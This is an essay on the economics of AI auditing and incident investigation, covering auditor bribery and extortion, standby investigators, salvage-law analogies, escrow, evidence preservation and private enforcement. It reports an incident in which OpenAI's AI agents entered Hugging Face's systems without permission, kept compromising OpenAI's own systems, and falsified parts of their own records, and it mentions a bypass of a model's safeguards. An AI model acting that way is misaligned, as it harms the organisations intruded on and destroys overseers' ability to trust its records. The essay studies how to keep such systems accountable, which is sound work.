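Suppose a developer could save $3 million by skipping a safety measure that the law requires. The auditor has a 10% chance of noticing, and the fine is $50 million. Skipping the measure would cost an average of $5 million in fines, so the developer complies. But if the auditor takes a bribe and they split the avoided fine equally, the developer pays only $25 million when caught, or $2.5 million on average, and is now better off skipping the measure.

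Extortion, by contrast, makes it more expensive to obey the law. Suppose a developer that obeys the law still has a 4% chance of having to pay $25 million to stop a false report. Obeying then costs it $1 million on average. Breaking the law costs $2.5 million in expected bribes, which is only $1.5 million more than obeying it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that bribery leads too many people to take part in a harmful activity by making it cheaper, while extortion discourages participation. In AI, extortion could drive careful developers away from voluntary audits, even though they have the least to hide.

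A penalty for bribery can help even when it doesn't stop the bribe, because it makes the violation more expensive for the developer. If the auditor in the example faces an expected penalty of $10 million, it will demand about $30 million instead of $25 million. Both sides can still gain from a bribe until the expected penalty reaches $50 million. In Mookherjee and Png's model of a corruptible inspector, a slightly higher penalty may also just raise the bribe, and it takes a large increase to end bribery. But in that model a higher penalty can also increase pollution.

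Extortion is harder to deal with, and Polinsky and Shavell concluded that the state should not penalise it. If the penalty is too low to stop extortion, it only adds to what innocent people pay. If it is high enough, the enforcer will instead report the innocent person to collect the state's reward for each reported violation, which is worse for that person. The argument assumes that the enforcer can make a false accusation effortlessly and that the victim knows the threat is real. Polinsky and Shavell accept that penalties may be desirable if either assumption is wrong. Both assumptions are probably wrong in AI auditing, since an auditor would have to fabricate test results or records, and a developer would often suspect that the auditor was bluffing.

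Paying an auditor for each violation it reports would discourage bribery but encourage extortion. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, with a fine of $10,000, the state would have to reward enforcers $8,000 to stop them from taking bribes, but any reward above $638 would make it profitable for them to accuse innocent people. This is another reason to pay auditors a fixed fee and rely on back-checks, which can expose both hidden and invented violations.

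Two other measures could reduce what a developer would pay for an auditor's silence. Burlando and Motta (2007), in *Self Reporting Reduces Corruption in Law Enforcement*, argue for letting violators report themselves. If a developer could confess and pay $20 million instead of $50 million, it would never pay an auditor more than $20 million to say nothing. AB 1405 would also require auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so a developer that bribed its auditor would know that the evidence still existed and that the auditor could demand more money later. Polinsky and Shavell note that a person who expects repeated demands may refuse to pay even the first bribe, unless the enforcer can hand over the proof or avoid collecting it.

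Extortion by an AI auditor will often be difficult to tell from caution. An auditor that asks for three more weeks of tests may have a real doubt or may be waiting for a better offer. Since there is no agreed way to measure the risk, a developer would struggle to prove which it is.

### What has happened so far

There is no known public case of an AI auditor, investigator or insider demanding extra money after an incident. The $45 million payment, the auditor that sells its silence and the insurer that stalls a frontier developer's claim are predictions based on theory and on other industries.

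The closest real case to the restart example involved a government. On 12 June 2026, the United States applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Customers had been without Fable 5 for 18 days when the government lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

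Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. These are valuable concessions, although Anthropic described them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. There is no report of a fee. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could also have endangered Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised the policymaking as ad hoc and transactional.

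The case illustrates how a suspension can press a developer to make concessions, but it doesn't show how much of what Anthropic offered was due to that pressure. Such concessions can also make a model less useful. Anthropic says the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, even though the weaker models it tested could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A body that has to approve a restart may prefer too much caution, because it would be blamed for another incident, while the developer would lose any customers put off by the restrictions. A private auditor would have the same preference, but none of the American laws described earlier appears to give one the legal power that the government had to keep Fable 5 offline.

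The Hugging Face investigation, for which METR and Redwood Research took no payment, provides some evidence against the theory. OpenAI was under great pressure when it announced its agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. California had just sued the company, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI badly needed credible evaluators, but METR still got a narrower scope than it had proposed. One likely reason is that OpenAI didn't need METR's approval to keep operating, so delay did it little harm.

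The developer's leverage over its auditors is much better documented. NPR described a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and their evaluators, and METR and Redwood said concern about future invitations had affected how they wrote their report. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor could also become too reliant on regular contracts from one company, though they don't report a case of this.

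The lack of known demands for money is only weak evidence that auditors wouldn't make them. There have been few serious incidents, and the best-known investigators are funded by donations. Audit contracts are also often confidential, and if an auditor charged an exorbitant fee, neither it nor the developer that paid would have much reason to publish the price.

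## Fixing the terms of an incident response in advance

Nobody has reported an AI auditor using an incident to demand extra money, but shipowners have faced similar demands for centuries. In 1849 the American whaling ship *Richmond* ran aground near the Bering Strait, far from any port, and three other whalers bought her oil at an improvised auction for a dollar a barrel or less. The US Supreme Court refused to uphold the sale in *Post v. Jones*. In 1903 an English court set aside the agreement of a tug master who had offered a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope", and awarded him £200 instead.

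William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1978 that the law of salvage, which governs payment for rescuing ships and cargo, is meant to reproduce the terms both sides would have agreed to before the voyage. An AI developer can agree to such terms by signing a contract with an investigator before an incident. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of what that contract should contain, because OpenAI and its investigators settled their terms after the attack.

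### The Hugging Face terms

OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 and disclosed this the next day. It reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, and three investigators started work in OpenAI's offices that evening. Two were from METR and the third was a Redwood employee on contract to METR. The investigators took no fee, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that the team used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

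The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten at night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They began with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) and received about 200 more during the visit. The full set of messages between agents arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

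OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. By then both sides had found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack, roughly 30% by OpenAI's count. OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts for the last visit, some of which the investigators already had. These covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

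The agreement limited the work to seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents kept compromising its systems after that. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts".

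OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, without having seen OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day. They thanked OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first planned, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. But the investigators got four of their six days, and most of their evidence, because OpenAI chose to give them more than it had agreed to.

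### What starts the contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the investigators nine days after linking its agents to the attack. The delay cost OpenAI little, because the attack hadn't interrupted its products. In the earlier example, where a suspended model costs the developer $3 million a day, the same delay would cost $27 million before the investigators started work. If a contract is already in place but its trigger is vague, either side can use the cost of delay to demand new terms in return for agreeing that the contract applies.

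A good trigger is an event that outsiders can see. The contract could start when a regulator suspends a model, when the developer withdraws one for more than a day for safety reasons, or when there is credible evidence that a system entered another organisation's computers without permission. The developer, its insurer, the regulator and the victim should each be able to start the contract. If only the developer can, the developer may wait until it has prepared its own account of the incident.

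A narrow trigger misses incidents that nobody anticipated, but a broad one means paying for false alarms. Triggers based on what the developer knows also give it a reason not to look for incidents. A small first stage reduces the cost of a broad trigger. The investigator could spend two days on a remote assessment at a fixed price and then report whether the full contract should start. American rules for ships use similar stages, in which the salvage company named in a ship's response plan should be able to give remote advice within an hour and send its engineers later.

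### A second auditor on standby

The auditor that cleared the system shouldn't investigate its failure, since it would prefer to find a cause outside its own audit. It should still have to hand over its records and answer questions. This ban should cover only organisations whose approval of the failed system or control the developer relied on. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month before the attack, and that model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. A ban on anyone who had ever tested an OpenAI model would have excluded METR, the best-known investigator in the field.

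The developer therefore needs a second auditor that already knows its systems. In the example, the current auditor can clear a restart in 10 days and a newcomer in 40, which gives the current auditor a bargaining range of $90 million. A pre-qualified second auditor that can clear it in 15 days cuts the range to $15 million. If the developer and the current auditor split the range equally, the extra payment falls from $45 million to $7.5 million. At a 5% yearly risk of an incident, the developer saves an average of about $1.9 million a year.

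Suppose the second auditor needs $2 million to learn the systems and build tools, plus $600,000 a year for staff time, security and a practice exercise. Over five years, the standby costs an average of $1 million a year, about $900,000 less than it saves the developer. If the yearly risk is below about 2.7%, it costs more than it saves.

This comparison leaves out two opposing effects. The current auditor will probably raise its ordinary fee once it can't expect a windfall, but a smaller windfall also makes careless work less attractive. In the example, the advantage of a quick audit over a careful one falls from $2.15 million to about $1 million a year. The standby could also do the back-checks that a good audit contract needs anyway, which would spread its cost over two jobs.

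An auditor under contract may still have no one free when an incident happens. In Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Sharing a standby team is cheaper for developers, but two of them may need it at once. If six developers each have a 5% chance of needing the team in a given year, the chance that at least two will need it that year is about 3%, provided their incidents are unrelated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents, and METR was brought in on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The contract should therefore reserve named people and specify which developer has priority if two need help at once.

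The developer may also try to replace the standby once it sees where the investigation is going. The American rules, which have applied to oil tankers since 2011 and to many other large ships since 2014, require owners to arrange salvage and firefighting contracts beforehand and to get the Coast Guard's approval to use a different company in an emergency. When the car carrier *Golden Ray* capsized off Georgia in 2019, its owner disagreed with the salvage company named in its plan over how to remove the wreck. The Coast Guard let the owner bring in a competitor, the original company failed to stop this in court, and the work lasted until October 2021. The owner may have had good reasons, but the case shows that a dispute over method can lead an owner to replace its standby company.

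### The price list and the retainer

A standby auditor without a fixed price can demand as much as the auditor it was meant to restrain. If the current auditor is barred from clearing the restart, the developer's only alternative to the standby is the newcomer, who needs 25 days longer. Avoiding that delay is worth $75 million, and splitting this amount equally gives the standby $37.5 million. The table compares the arrangements, leaving out ordinary fees.

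| Who clears the restart | Days offline | Cost of delay | Extra payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current auditor, no standby | 10 | $30 million | $45 million | $75 million |
| Current auditor, with a standby available | 10 | $30 million | $7.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Newcomer, with the current auditor barred | 40 | $120 million | None | $120 million |
| Standby, with no agreed price | 15 | $45 million | $37.5 million | $82.5 million |
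| Standby, at an agreed price | 15 | $45 million | None | $45 million |

Barring the current auditor adds $45 million to the developer's cost per incident if there is no standby, but only $7.5 million if there is a standby at an agreed price. The standby is therefore worth most to a developer that wants an independent investigator.

The shipping industry has tried several ways of fixing the price of salvage. Under Lloyd's Open Form, the best-known salvage contract, the salvor starts work at once without agreeing on a sum with the captain, and an arbitrator in London later sets the reward according to the danger, the skill involved and the value saved. This avoids delays from haggling and prevents the salvor from exploiting the captain's desperation. A 1989 international convention also lets courts change a salvage contract if someone accepted unfair terms under the influence of danger, or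 if the payment is far too high or too low for the work.

However, owners don't know what they will have to pay, and an award can take a year or more. Use of the form has fallen from well over a hundred cases a year in the 1980s to a few dozen recently, as owners have negotiated cheaper contracts instead. Salvors complain that negotiating wastes time in an emergency. The form also pays the salvor only if it saves something, a principle called "no cure, no pay". AI contracts shouldn't copy that principle, because an investigator that earned its fee only if the model restarted would have a reason to clear an unsafe model.

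A tariff suits AI better. Since 1999 salvors have been able to add the SCOPIC clause to Lloyd's Open Form, which entitles them to agreed daily rates for people, tugs and equipment, plus 25%, even if they save nothing. The American rules also require a funding agreement with set rates, so that negotiations over money don't delay the response. An AI contract could list daily rates for engineers, security specialists and interviewers, a surcharge for night work, and the computing that the developer must provide. Computing belongs on the list because the Hugging Face investigators' initial limits slowed their analysis. OpenAI raised these limits tenfold over the three visits.

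Daily rates reward slow work, so the contract should require a neutral person to approve any extension beyond, say, 30 days. The retainer also has to pay for keeping staff available. Some cybersecurity firms offer retainers with no annual fee, which fix the hourly rate but typically don't reserve staff. With such a retainer, the developer in the example would get a good price but might still wait 40 days.

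### Money held in escrow

Even after agreeing on a price, an investigator still has to collect payment from the developer it is investigating. The developer could delay payment until the investigator words the report more favorably, and the investigator could refuse to finish until the developer pays. A neutral party can remove both threats by holding the money in escrow and releasing it as the work proceeds.

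Salvage has a similar arrangement because a shipowner may lose interest in paying once the ship is safe. Under Lloyd's Open Form, owners must provide security for the reward, and the salvor can generally stop them from removing the ship and cargo until they do. A salvor who invokes SCOPIC is entitled to $3 million in security within two working days. An AI investigator shouldn't have a salvor's power to hold the property, because withholding clearance until the developer pays is the hold-up that the contract is meant to prevent.

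A $2 million escrow deposit would cost the developer about $100,000 a year at 5% interest. The neutral party holding it should pay the investigator each week for documented time, without ever asking whether the developer is satisfied. Escrow fails if both sides must sign off on each payment, since either can then block it. It also doesn't help an unpaid investigator like METR, which depends on the developer for access.

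### Evidence to preserve

Whoever controls the only copy of the evidence can bargain with it. A developer can offer a log in return for milder wording, and an employee with a private copy can ask for money. The contract should therefore require the developer to copy a fixed list of records within a day of the trigger and deposit the copies with a neutral party. The list should include logs, messages between agents, the exact version of the model, its instructions, and its training records.

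OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the main model involved after the incident, so the Hugging Face investigators couldn't run experiments on it. This may have been a sensible safety measure, but a prior contract could have specified how investigators might test the model in isolation. OpenAI also said it couldn't reconstruct exactly when each agent acted within the time and computing available, so the investigators had to estimate the times. A preservation clause helps here only if the developer records those times, and a yearly exercise would test whether it does.

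A definition of complete evidence, set in advance, would probably have changed this investigation more than any other term. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken much longer, and the investigators agreed to describe the gaps. If OpenAI had refused to extend the work after the second visit, the investigators' report would have missed the successful falsification of records. A contract could require the developer to provide every transcript that matches agreed search terms and let the investigator test a random sample for completeness.

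Even a perfect copy may preserve false evidence. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them, but they couldn't rule it out. Logs should therefore go continuously to a separate system that the AI agents can't change. Investigators can have security breaches too. In August, METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using a model. Its security consultant found no further compromise. A neutral archive with supervised access would limit what a thief could get from an investigator, but the archive would also be an attractive target.

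### A deadline for publication

The contract should set a publication date and limit the grounds for redaction. Without a date, a developer can trade permission to publish for softer conclusions, and an investigator can threaten to publish at the worst moment for the developer.

A single early deadline could force investigators to report on incomplete evidence. If a contract had required the Hugging Face investigators to publish on 7 August, they would have relied on transcripts that covered less than a third of the activity. A better contract would require a short factual statement after two weeks, a full report after six, and a correction whenever important new evidence appears. The developer would have ten business days to request redactions, as in an ordinary audit contract.

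Terms agreed in advance might also have let readers see more of the evidence. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish thirty and had them paraphrase others. In the New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

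Even generous terms can leave readers with little evidence. Under their October agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about incidents. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it couldn't discuss. After an incident, the investigator should also give the complete report to a regulator, so that someone outside the company can check the conclusions.

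A contract signed years before an incident can also become outdated. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, even though the review appeared five days after Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. Still, a standby contract should automatically give the evaluator any broader publication rights that the developer later gives another evaluator.

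### Decisions while the model is offline

No contract can describe every incident. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in 2008 that a contract also shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who feel cheated do worse work. A fixed price avoids bargaining but can leave an investigator resentful when an incident turns out to be ten times larger than expected. Someone therefore needs to be able to adjust the contract quickly.

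Since 1998, British law has allowed either side of most building contracts to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must follow the decision until a court, an arbitrator or a new agreement replaces it, so work can continue while they argue about the final bill. AI contracts need a similar but faster process, because a 28-day wait would cost $84 million for an AI model that loses $3 million a day. The contract should name a neutral expert in advance, with a substitute, who must settle questions of access, scope and price within 48 hours. Longer arbitration can correct the payments later.

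The neutral expert also has to control renegotiation. Suppose the standby investigator stops work on the fifth day and asks for more money. It needs another 10 days to finish, while a newcomer would need 40, so the developer would pay up to $90 million to avoid the extra 30 days, as much as it would have paid with no standby. The contract should require the investigator to continue at the listed price during any dispute and to forfeit a bond if it walks out. Any price increase agreed during the incident should be void unless the neutral expert approves it. The developer could also keep the current auditor as an emergency replacement, with a back-check of its work. The current auditor can clear the restart in 10 days, so the standby would gain nothing by walking out.

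A contract agreed before an incident should set a maximum price but only a minimum level of access, so the investigator can still ask for more evidence afterward. An investigator's leverage after an incident can win it better evidence than a developer would need to offer when writing the contract in a quiet year. If OpenAI alone had drafted terms in advance, they could therefore have made the Hugging Face investigation narrower.

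The main weakness of a quick decision is that the neutral expert may know too little about the system. Each side will also want to appoint someone it expects to favour it, and an expert who hopes for more appointments has a reason to please the side that appoints more often. A regulator or professional body could instead keep a list of experts and choose from it at random. No private arbitrator can make a regulator accept the investigator's clearance, so the regulator should approve the procedure in advance.

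### What an insurer can add

Cyber insurers already arrange many of the terms of an incident response in advance. A typical policy gives the customer a hotline and a panel of approved lawyers, forensic investigators and other responders whose rates the insurer has negotiated. A company that hires someone else without the insurer's permission may not get all its money back. The insurer deals with many incidents, so a responder that overcharges one customer risks losing work from the insurer's other customers. But insurers rarely publish the agreed rates, which makes it hard to tell how much the panels save.

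An AI insurer would have less of this advantage. If six frontier developers each had a 5% yearly risk of an incident, they would together have one about every three years. Few investigators would lower their prices for such an infrequent customer. Insurers could still help by negotiating together, paying for the standby investigator out of premiums, and choosing it without the developer's involvement. They can also supply cash at once, which matters most to a smaller developer whose income stops when its model goes offline.

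But the cash may not arrive if the insurer disputes the claim. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses in the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, and its property insurers argued that an exclusion for war applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected this argument in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. An AI insurance policy should therefore require the insurer to pay for the investigation separately and immediately, even if it disputes the rest of the claim. If the insurer wins the dispute, it can recover the cost from the developer.

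Cover can also disappear after an incident. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An insurer needs some protection against false applications, but cover for the investigator's fee should continue even if the rest of the policy is cancelled. Otherwise, developers that lied on their applications would be the hardest to investigate.

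Insurers may also prefer cheap investigations. Once a model is running again, an insurer with a one-year policy gains little from paying to find out why the developer's management missed the problem. To counter this, the contract can specify in advance which questions the investigation will cover, and reserve money for finding the causes of the incident as well as for restarting the model.

A privileged report is a bigger problem for the public. Legal privilege and related rules can keep documents prepared for a lawsuit from the other side, so companies often have a lawyer hire the investigator. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in cybersecurity for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted how they communicated with the client, and sometimes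 refused to share findings with the insurer. Lawyers also often insisted on investigators who knew little about the client's systems, whereas a standby investigator would already know them.

Companies have a legal reason to be reluctant to use a familiar firm. Capital One, an American bank, already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant when it suffered a data breach in 2019. After the breach, the bank's lawyers directed Mandiant's work and tried to keep its report confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, partly because Mandiant would have produced a similar one under the existing contract. A standby contract can therefore make it easier for victims to find out what happened, which gives developers a reason not to sign one. Lawmakers could require developers to have such a contract. They could also limit the use of the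 investigator's opinions in court, as American law does for official reports on air accidents, while leaving the underlying facts available to victims.

### When a retainer buys silence

A developer could also use retainers to keep knowledgeable people quiet. If only three organisations have the skills to investigate its systems, it could pay each $600,000 a year, or $1.8 million in total, to ensure that none of them works for victims or a competitor. Ordinary rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest would keep them silent without the developer having to ask. A regulator should limit how many investigators one developer can retain, and no retainer should prevent an investigator from working for a public authority.

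The annual payment can also affect what a standby investigator says in ordinary years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A standby investigator has the same worry if the developer can cancel its retainer, and more so if it does other business with the developer. Tom's Guide reported on an open letter from evaluators who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The same rule should apply to standby investigators.

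If possible, an insurer or pooled fund should pay the retainer, and it should run for a fixed term that the developer can't end because of criticism. The developer should publish the investigator's name, the annual sum and any change in it, since a sudden increase after a critical finding would be suspicious. The investigator should keep the right to report a serious danger to the authorities at any time, even when the developer says the contract's trigger has not been met.

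## Using fines and lawsuits after the harm

An incident contract sets who will investigate and at what price, but it doesn't punish a careless developer or compensate the people harmed by the developer's systems. Fines and lawsuits can do both, but only if someone finds the violation and brings a case. Since the 1970s, economists have disagreed about whether to leave that work to salaried officials or to use private enforcement, in which private parties detect or prosecute violations and keep some or all of the penalty.

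### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Besides their bond for honest officials, Becker and Stigler proposed letting any person or firm investigate violations and take violators to court. A successful enforcer would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would pay the defendant's legal costs. The main attraction is that this removes the motive for bribery. In the earlier example, a developer facing a $50 million fine could buy an auditor's silence for $25 million because the auditor got nothing from the fine. An enforcer entitled to the full $50 million would refuse any smaller bribe, and the developer wouldn't offer a larger one.

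Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that high fines would then attract too much enforcement. Suppose each developer that uses an unsafe practice does $10 million of harm. If the government caught all of them, a $10 million fine would be enough. But catching everyone is expensive, so the government does better to catch one in ten and fine each of them $100 million. Developers still expect to pay $10 million on average, and the government saves most of the search costs. A private enforcer, however, would collect $100 million for each developer it caught. If this attracts enough enforcers to catch four in ten, the average fine rises to $40 million, four times the harm. Developers may then give up useful work to avoid the risk of being fined.

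A public agency can ignore how much money a case would bring in because its budget doesn't depend on the fines. It can also ignore harmless violations of a badly worded law, while private enforcers would bring any case that pays. For example, a ban on AI agents entering other computers without permission might cover an agent that opened a web page the site's owner had forgotten to lock, but an official would probably drop that case.

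In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1979) found the opposite problem when the harm is very large. Private enforcers have to cover their costs from fines, but fines can't exceed what violators own, and nobody pays a fine once everyone obeys the law. Suppose it costs $12 million a year to watch six developers closely enough that none breaks the rules. A government might pay that to prevent a $1 billion disaster. A private enforcer would collect nothing and lose $12 million, so it would watch less closely and let some violations happen. Bounties failed for a similar reason in the audit model by Bova and colleagues.

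Together, the two papers suggest that private enforcers would bring too many AI cases about common, moderately harmful violations, such as misleading advertisements, and too few about dangerous testing. In Polinsky's numerical example, public enforcement was the best choice for the most harmful violations even though it was the most expensive.

### Attempts to repair the idea

The government could pay enforcers more or less than the fine. Polinsky showed that the right payment can produce the ideal amount of enforcement if private enforcers compete and are cheaper than officials, but generally not if there is only one private enforcer. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, point out that a reward smaller than the fine brings back the motive for bribery, while a larger one lets an enforcer profit by paying people to break the law and then turning them in.

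Competition among enforcers can prevent bribery only if several of them have the evidence, because a developer that pays one for silence would still face the others. In frontier AI, often only one auditor has seen the relevant logs, so its silence is worth paying for. A good incident contract would keep the logs in a neutral archive, where other enforcers could also get them.

In 1984 the economist David Friedman proposed a different solution. The court would set the average punishment per violation, including violations that go undetected, rather than the fine for each violator caught. The enforcer would keep the fines it collected, minus the costs of collection. If the average were $10 million, an enforcer that caught one violator in ten could collect $100 million from each, while one that caught half of them could collect only $20 million from each. Catching a larger share would bring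 in no extra money, so the enforcer would choose the combination of catch rate and fine that cost it least.

This answers Landes and Posner's objection in theory, but the court has to know what share of violations the enforcer catches. That might be possible for parking offences, but it is much harder for serious AI violations, which are rare and may never be discovered. A developer with only $20 million also couldn't pay a $100 million fine in full, so the threat of one would deter it less.

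Rosenberg and Sullivan (2018) propose combining public and private enforcement of competition law. A public authority would start with the exclusive right to sue, and would auction a licence to bring a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many victims. The winning bidder would keep whatever the court awarded, and the victims would share the auction price. Only one firm would then prepare the case, and it would have little reason to settle for too little. For AI, however, bidders who couldn't see the developer's private records would have to guess what they contained, so they would bid low and the victims would get less.

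### Deterrence that a victim could buy

Eighteenth-century England had no public officials like today's police or prosecutors. A victim who wanted a thief punished usually had to prosecute privately, and a conviction brought the victim no damages. James Bailey spent over £66 to recover a stolen horse and prosecute the thief, and the court repaid about £38 (Friedman 1995, *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century*). A horse was worth between £10 and £50, so prosecuting could easily cost more than the theft.

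This gave thieves a reason to expect that victims would let them go. Victims wanted thieves to expect prosecution, but once the theft had happened, most had little to gain from prosecuting. Thousands of prosecution associations dealt with this problem. A typical association had 20 to 100 members from the same area, who paid into a common pool that covered the cost of prosecuting crimes against any of them. It published its members' names in the local newspaper.

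Friedman argues that the main purpose of these associations was commitment, though some historians consider them a form of insurance. Because a member had already paid for the prosecution before the crime, a thief who read the list of members had a reason to rob someone else. A potential victim could therefore buy deterrence for himself. An incident contract also funds a response before anyone knows who will need it.

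The associations can't explain the whole system, since most people probably didn't join one. Friedman suggests that many victims began a prosecution hoping the accused would pay them to drop it. He admits this is a conjecture, and only 28 of 227 prosecutors in one sample failed to bring an indictment. The government also offered rewards for convictions, but these led to accusations that people had framed the innocent or lured others into crime. In one case, prosecutors who had set up the crime stood to gain £120. The government largely abandoned the rewards in the early 1750s.

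Hospitals, banks and software platforms could form a similar association against AI developers, with a prepaid fund for investigations and lawsuits. A thief could choose a victim who wasn't a member, but a developer doesn't know whose systems its agents might enter. The threat of a lawsuit from members would therefore also protect non-members, which gives each organisation a reason to leave joining and paying to others. If a developer blocked its agents from members' systems, the association would no longer protect non-members.

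### Who would bring the cases

Injured users are the most obvious private enforcers in AI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs say the company's chatbot contributed to the harm, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards. Such plaintiffs know what happened to them but not what the developer knew. Becker and Stigler's loser-pays rule could also deter them from suing, because few people would risk owing a developer $2 million in legal costs to pursue a $50,000 claim.

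Some people sue before anyone is hurt. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit asking a federal court to keep the company from deploying its products in Hawaii, where the writer lives. A share of fines would do little to encourage such a lawsuit, because it aims to stop an activity.

Whistleblowers inside the company have better evidence and far more to lose. Suppose a researcher would lose $5 million in future pay by suing, has a 50% chance of winning, and would receive 20% of the penalty. The penalty would have to be at least $50 million for the researcher to break even. A smaller penalty would attract only people who had already lost their jobs or who cared about more than money.

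Testers could earn bounties by searching released models for violations. They could help find failures that anyone can reproduce, but they couldn't see what happens inside the company. They could also provoke the failures they report. If an agent attacks a computer after a tester has spent a week pushing it to do so, the attack is much weaker evidence of negligence than an unprompted one. A bounty should therefore depend on the tester's complete record, including failed attempts.

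Rival auditors can recognise poor work, but an accusation could win them both the reward and the accused auditor's client. Paying them a fixed fee for a back-check is safer than giving them a share of the fine.

### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act is the largest American test of private enforcement. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. The case stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

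In the year to September 2024, the Justice Department reported recoveries of more than $2.9 billion under the act, about $2.4 billion of it from whistleblowers' cases. Whistleblowers received over $400 million and filed 979 new cases. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied several large Medicare cases and estimated that they saved the programme far more by deterring further fraud than they recovered.

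The reward is much smaller than the penalty, which should limit overenforcement but could make it worthwhile for a defendant to bribe the whistleblower. The act deals with this by requiring written consent from the court and the Attorney General before a whistleblower can drop the case. This requirement is probably the feature most worth copying, because it would prevent a developer from ending a case by privately paying the whistleblower.

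The act has also attracted people who sue for a living. In December 2018 the government asked courts to dismiss about ten lawsuits that firms connected to a single investor-backed group had filed against drug companies and their contractors. It said the group had obtained information from witnesses under false pretences. The government joins only a minority of whistleblowers' cases, but those produce most of the money recovered. This may be because many of the other cases are weak, but the government's help also makes strong cases easier to win.

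Some AI safety claims could already fall under the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle a claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win federal contracts. The whistleblower, a former security manager, received $2.61 million. An AI developer that lied about its safeguards to sell to a federal agency could face a similar case. The act wouldn't cover an attack on a private company like Hugging Face. The act's future is also uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that whistleblowers' power to sue on the government's behalf was unconstitutional. The ruling was appealed.

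### California's private attorneys general

California's Private Attorneys General Act, in force since 2004, lets workers sue employers for penalties that would otherwise go to the state. Until 2024 the state took 75% of the penalties and the workers 25%. State officials could investigate only a small fraction of complaints, so workers' lawsuits addressed many violations that officials would have missed.

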